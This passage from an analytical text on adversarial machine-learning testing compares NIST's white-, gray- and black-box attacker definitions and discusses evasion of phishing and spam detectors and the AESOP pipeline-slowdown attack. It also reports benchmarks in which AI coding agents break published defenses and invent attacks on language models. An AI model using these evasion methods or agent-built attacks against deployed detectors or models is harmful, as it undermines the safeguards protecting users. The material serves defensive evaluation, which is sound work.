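This evidence is incomplete because the researchers looked only at pages near the detector's decision boundary. If an attacker followed Biggio and colleagues' advice and lowered the score as far as possible, the detector would confidently accept the page and the analysts would never see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that some real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

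Their other two cases show why an easier method might appeal to an attacker. The first layers of Facebook's spam detector block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer may not know whether a model analyzed her message at all. A test that gives the attacker immediate answers from the last model therefore gives her far more feedback than the real spammer would get.

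The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, but the third-place team was the first to submit and the winner was the last. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack seems to take less effort if only queries are counted, but the third-place team may have spent much less time. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want specifications to include human effort, which none of the 88 research papers they reviewed had measured.

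Other recorded cases involve simple methods too. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing videos of someone else. But researchers have evaded a commercial email filter by training a surrogate model, so a lack of known attacks using more sophisticated methods doesn't mean those methods would fail.

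Later work has taken both sides of this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers of network intrusion detectors have neither gradients nor query access, so burdensome defenses against gradient attacks are hard to justify. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks work less well on commercial cloud services than research papers suggest. Nasr and colleagues, who used gradients to attack Gmail's file-type detector, respond to the objection about gradients by describing an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones. This attacker follows much the same procedure without computing a gradient, so an attacker who lacks gradients can still search systematically.

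### What NIST's definitions cover

A tester may have to use the official terms. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, defines three levels of knowledge:

- A **white-box** attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters.
- A **black-box** attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may have query access.
- A **gray-box** attacker is anywhere in between. She might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. She might also know the features and have data from the same distribution.

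| Item | How NIST treats it | What the tester has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Part of full knowledge; similar data is gray-box | Amount, labels and overlap |
| Features | An example of gray-box knowledge | Which ones she can read and change |
| Algorithm | Architecture and hyperparameters | The rest of the training procedure |
| Parameters | Mentioned under gray-box and in the section on white-box evasion | Whether she has all of them |
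| Queries | A capability, separate from knowledge | Number, timing and type of answer |
| Defense | Knowledge of it falls under white-box | Whether she knows the method, the parameters or neither |

The definitions leave some attackers without a clear label. An attacker who has the weights but not the training data is gray-box under the general definition but white-box under NIST's section on white-box evasion, which requires only the architecture and parameters. An attacker who has read about a defense but can only query the model also has no clear label, because NIST mentions knowledge of defenses only under white-box. A report that uses these labels should therefore also include the completed template.

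### Full knowledge or realistic knowledge

Testing against an attacker with full knowledge shows how much damage she could do if she learned everything, provided the tester uses a strong enough attack. The result doesn't depend on keeping anything secret, so a leak or a newly published paper doesn't make it out of date. This is the right test when the weights are public, when a researcher claims that a defense works in general, or when one successful attack would be very harmful.

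The same test poorly predicts how often attacks will succeed this year. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, argues that real attackers weigh costs against benefits and that worst cases are exceptional. An owner who prepares only for the worst case may spend a year hardening a model against gradient attacks while phishers get past it with blurred logos. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. Testing against realistic knowledge helps an owner estimate current risk and decide what to fix first, but the owner has to repeat the test whenever attackers can learn more from the product.

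Suppose a company is choosing between two defenses and gets these invented results:

| Defense | Realistic outsider succeeds | Fully informed attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 60% |

A tester who ran only the realistic test would choose A, and one who ran only the full-knowledge test would choose B. If p is the probability that an attacker is fully informed, the expected success rates are

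A: 10% + 80% · p

B: 20% + 40% · p.

A and B are equal on average when p is 25%. A is better below that, and B is better above it. The company can make this comparison only if it has both results for each defense. Secrecy accounts for 80 percentage points of A's protection and 40 of B's, which is the difference between the two columns. If a single successful attack would be disastrous, the company might still prefer B when p is small.

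### A gray-box assumption defended item by item

Anyone who tests a system against a realistic attacker has to justify their assumptions about what the attacker knows. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attack that aims to slow down a pipeline of several models instead of causing a wrong label. In one such pipeline, a detector finds objects in traffic images, then sends people to a face recognizer and cars to a license-plate reader. The attacker works out which route takes the most computation and alters an image so that the detector reports hundreds of false objects that will be sent down that route.

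Their gray-box attacker knows the pipeline's layout and can query each component, but has no weights or gradients. They give reasons for the main assumptions and say where each one stops being realistic:

| What the attacker needs | Why she could have it | When she would not |
|---|---|---|
| The architectures | Companies often use well-known ones, and documentation or response times can reveal which | The company built its own |
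| The most expensive route | Model repositories publish how much computation each architecture needs | The architecture has no published figures, so she has to measure |
| A gradient | She can use a public model from the same family as the detector | No similar model exists, so she needs a slower search by queries |

The second assumption holds even if her estimates are rough. In a realistic version of the traffic pipeline, the license-plate route needs about 32 times as much computation per object as the face route, so she could be wrong by a factor of ten and still choose correctly.

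Li and colleagues' justification for their gray-box attacker is incomplete, though, because their discussion of its limits does not explain how an outsider would learn the pipeline's layout or query each component separately. They also say that the attacker can rank the routes from public specifications without probing the deployed system, so the attack may not need all the access that their definition allows.

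With full knowledge, the attack multiplied the computation per image by 329 to about 2,400, depending on the pipeline, compared with 3.6 to 58 when it used gradients from a surrogate. The two sets of tests used different detectors, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much knowing the weights helps an attacker. The five pipelines also contained untrained or partly trained models, so the figures may not carry over to a working product. Even so, an owner can learn from the two results together that hiding the weights would help considerably but would not stop the attack.

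### AI agents that attack published defenses

The argument that real attackers prefer simple methods depends partly on cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is the engineering needed to build an attack tool, not the optimization. AI agents that write code could make that engineering much cheaper.

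Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents could turn a published defense into a working attack. They collected 51 implementations of image-classifier defenses from public research code, along with 24 simplified versions written for a course. An agent received the defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on changes. It broke a defense if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half of the original. The best agent on the research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progressed as follows:

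| Step | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full attack with many steps | 11 |

This agent broke 13 of the 24 simplified defenses, and an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. Much of the difficulty came from messy code. For instance, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow. Giving an agent the paper that described the defense did not help, because the agent usually got stuck before the description became useful.

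Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Even at the higher price, breaking 11 defenses in 51 attempts works out to about $17 per success, not counting the work of designing the agent.

These figures date from March 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received a library of existing attacks on language models and a program for scoring new ones. They invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods designed by researchers. Because the attacks targeted language models, this result doesn't show how often current agents can break image defenses.

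Cheap AI agents weaken one reason for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defense, which is that few attackers have the skill to design an attack on a particular defense. If the defense's code is public, an attacker may now need only a few dollars and a guess about which defense the product uses. But an agent doesn't give the attacker knowledge of a defense that the company has never revealed, and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had access to the complete defended classifier. An owner who wants to assume an unaware attacker should therefore show that the attacker has no way to discover the defense, rather than argue that the attacker couldn't exploit it.

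Testers can use the same agents to attack their own defenses before release. A successful attack shows with very little effort that the defense has failed, but the tester learns much less from an unsuccessful one. When Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the paper describing a successful attack, which existed for some of the defenses in their benchmark, its success rate did not significantly improve.
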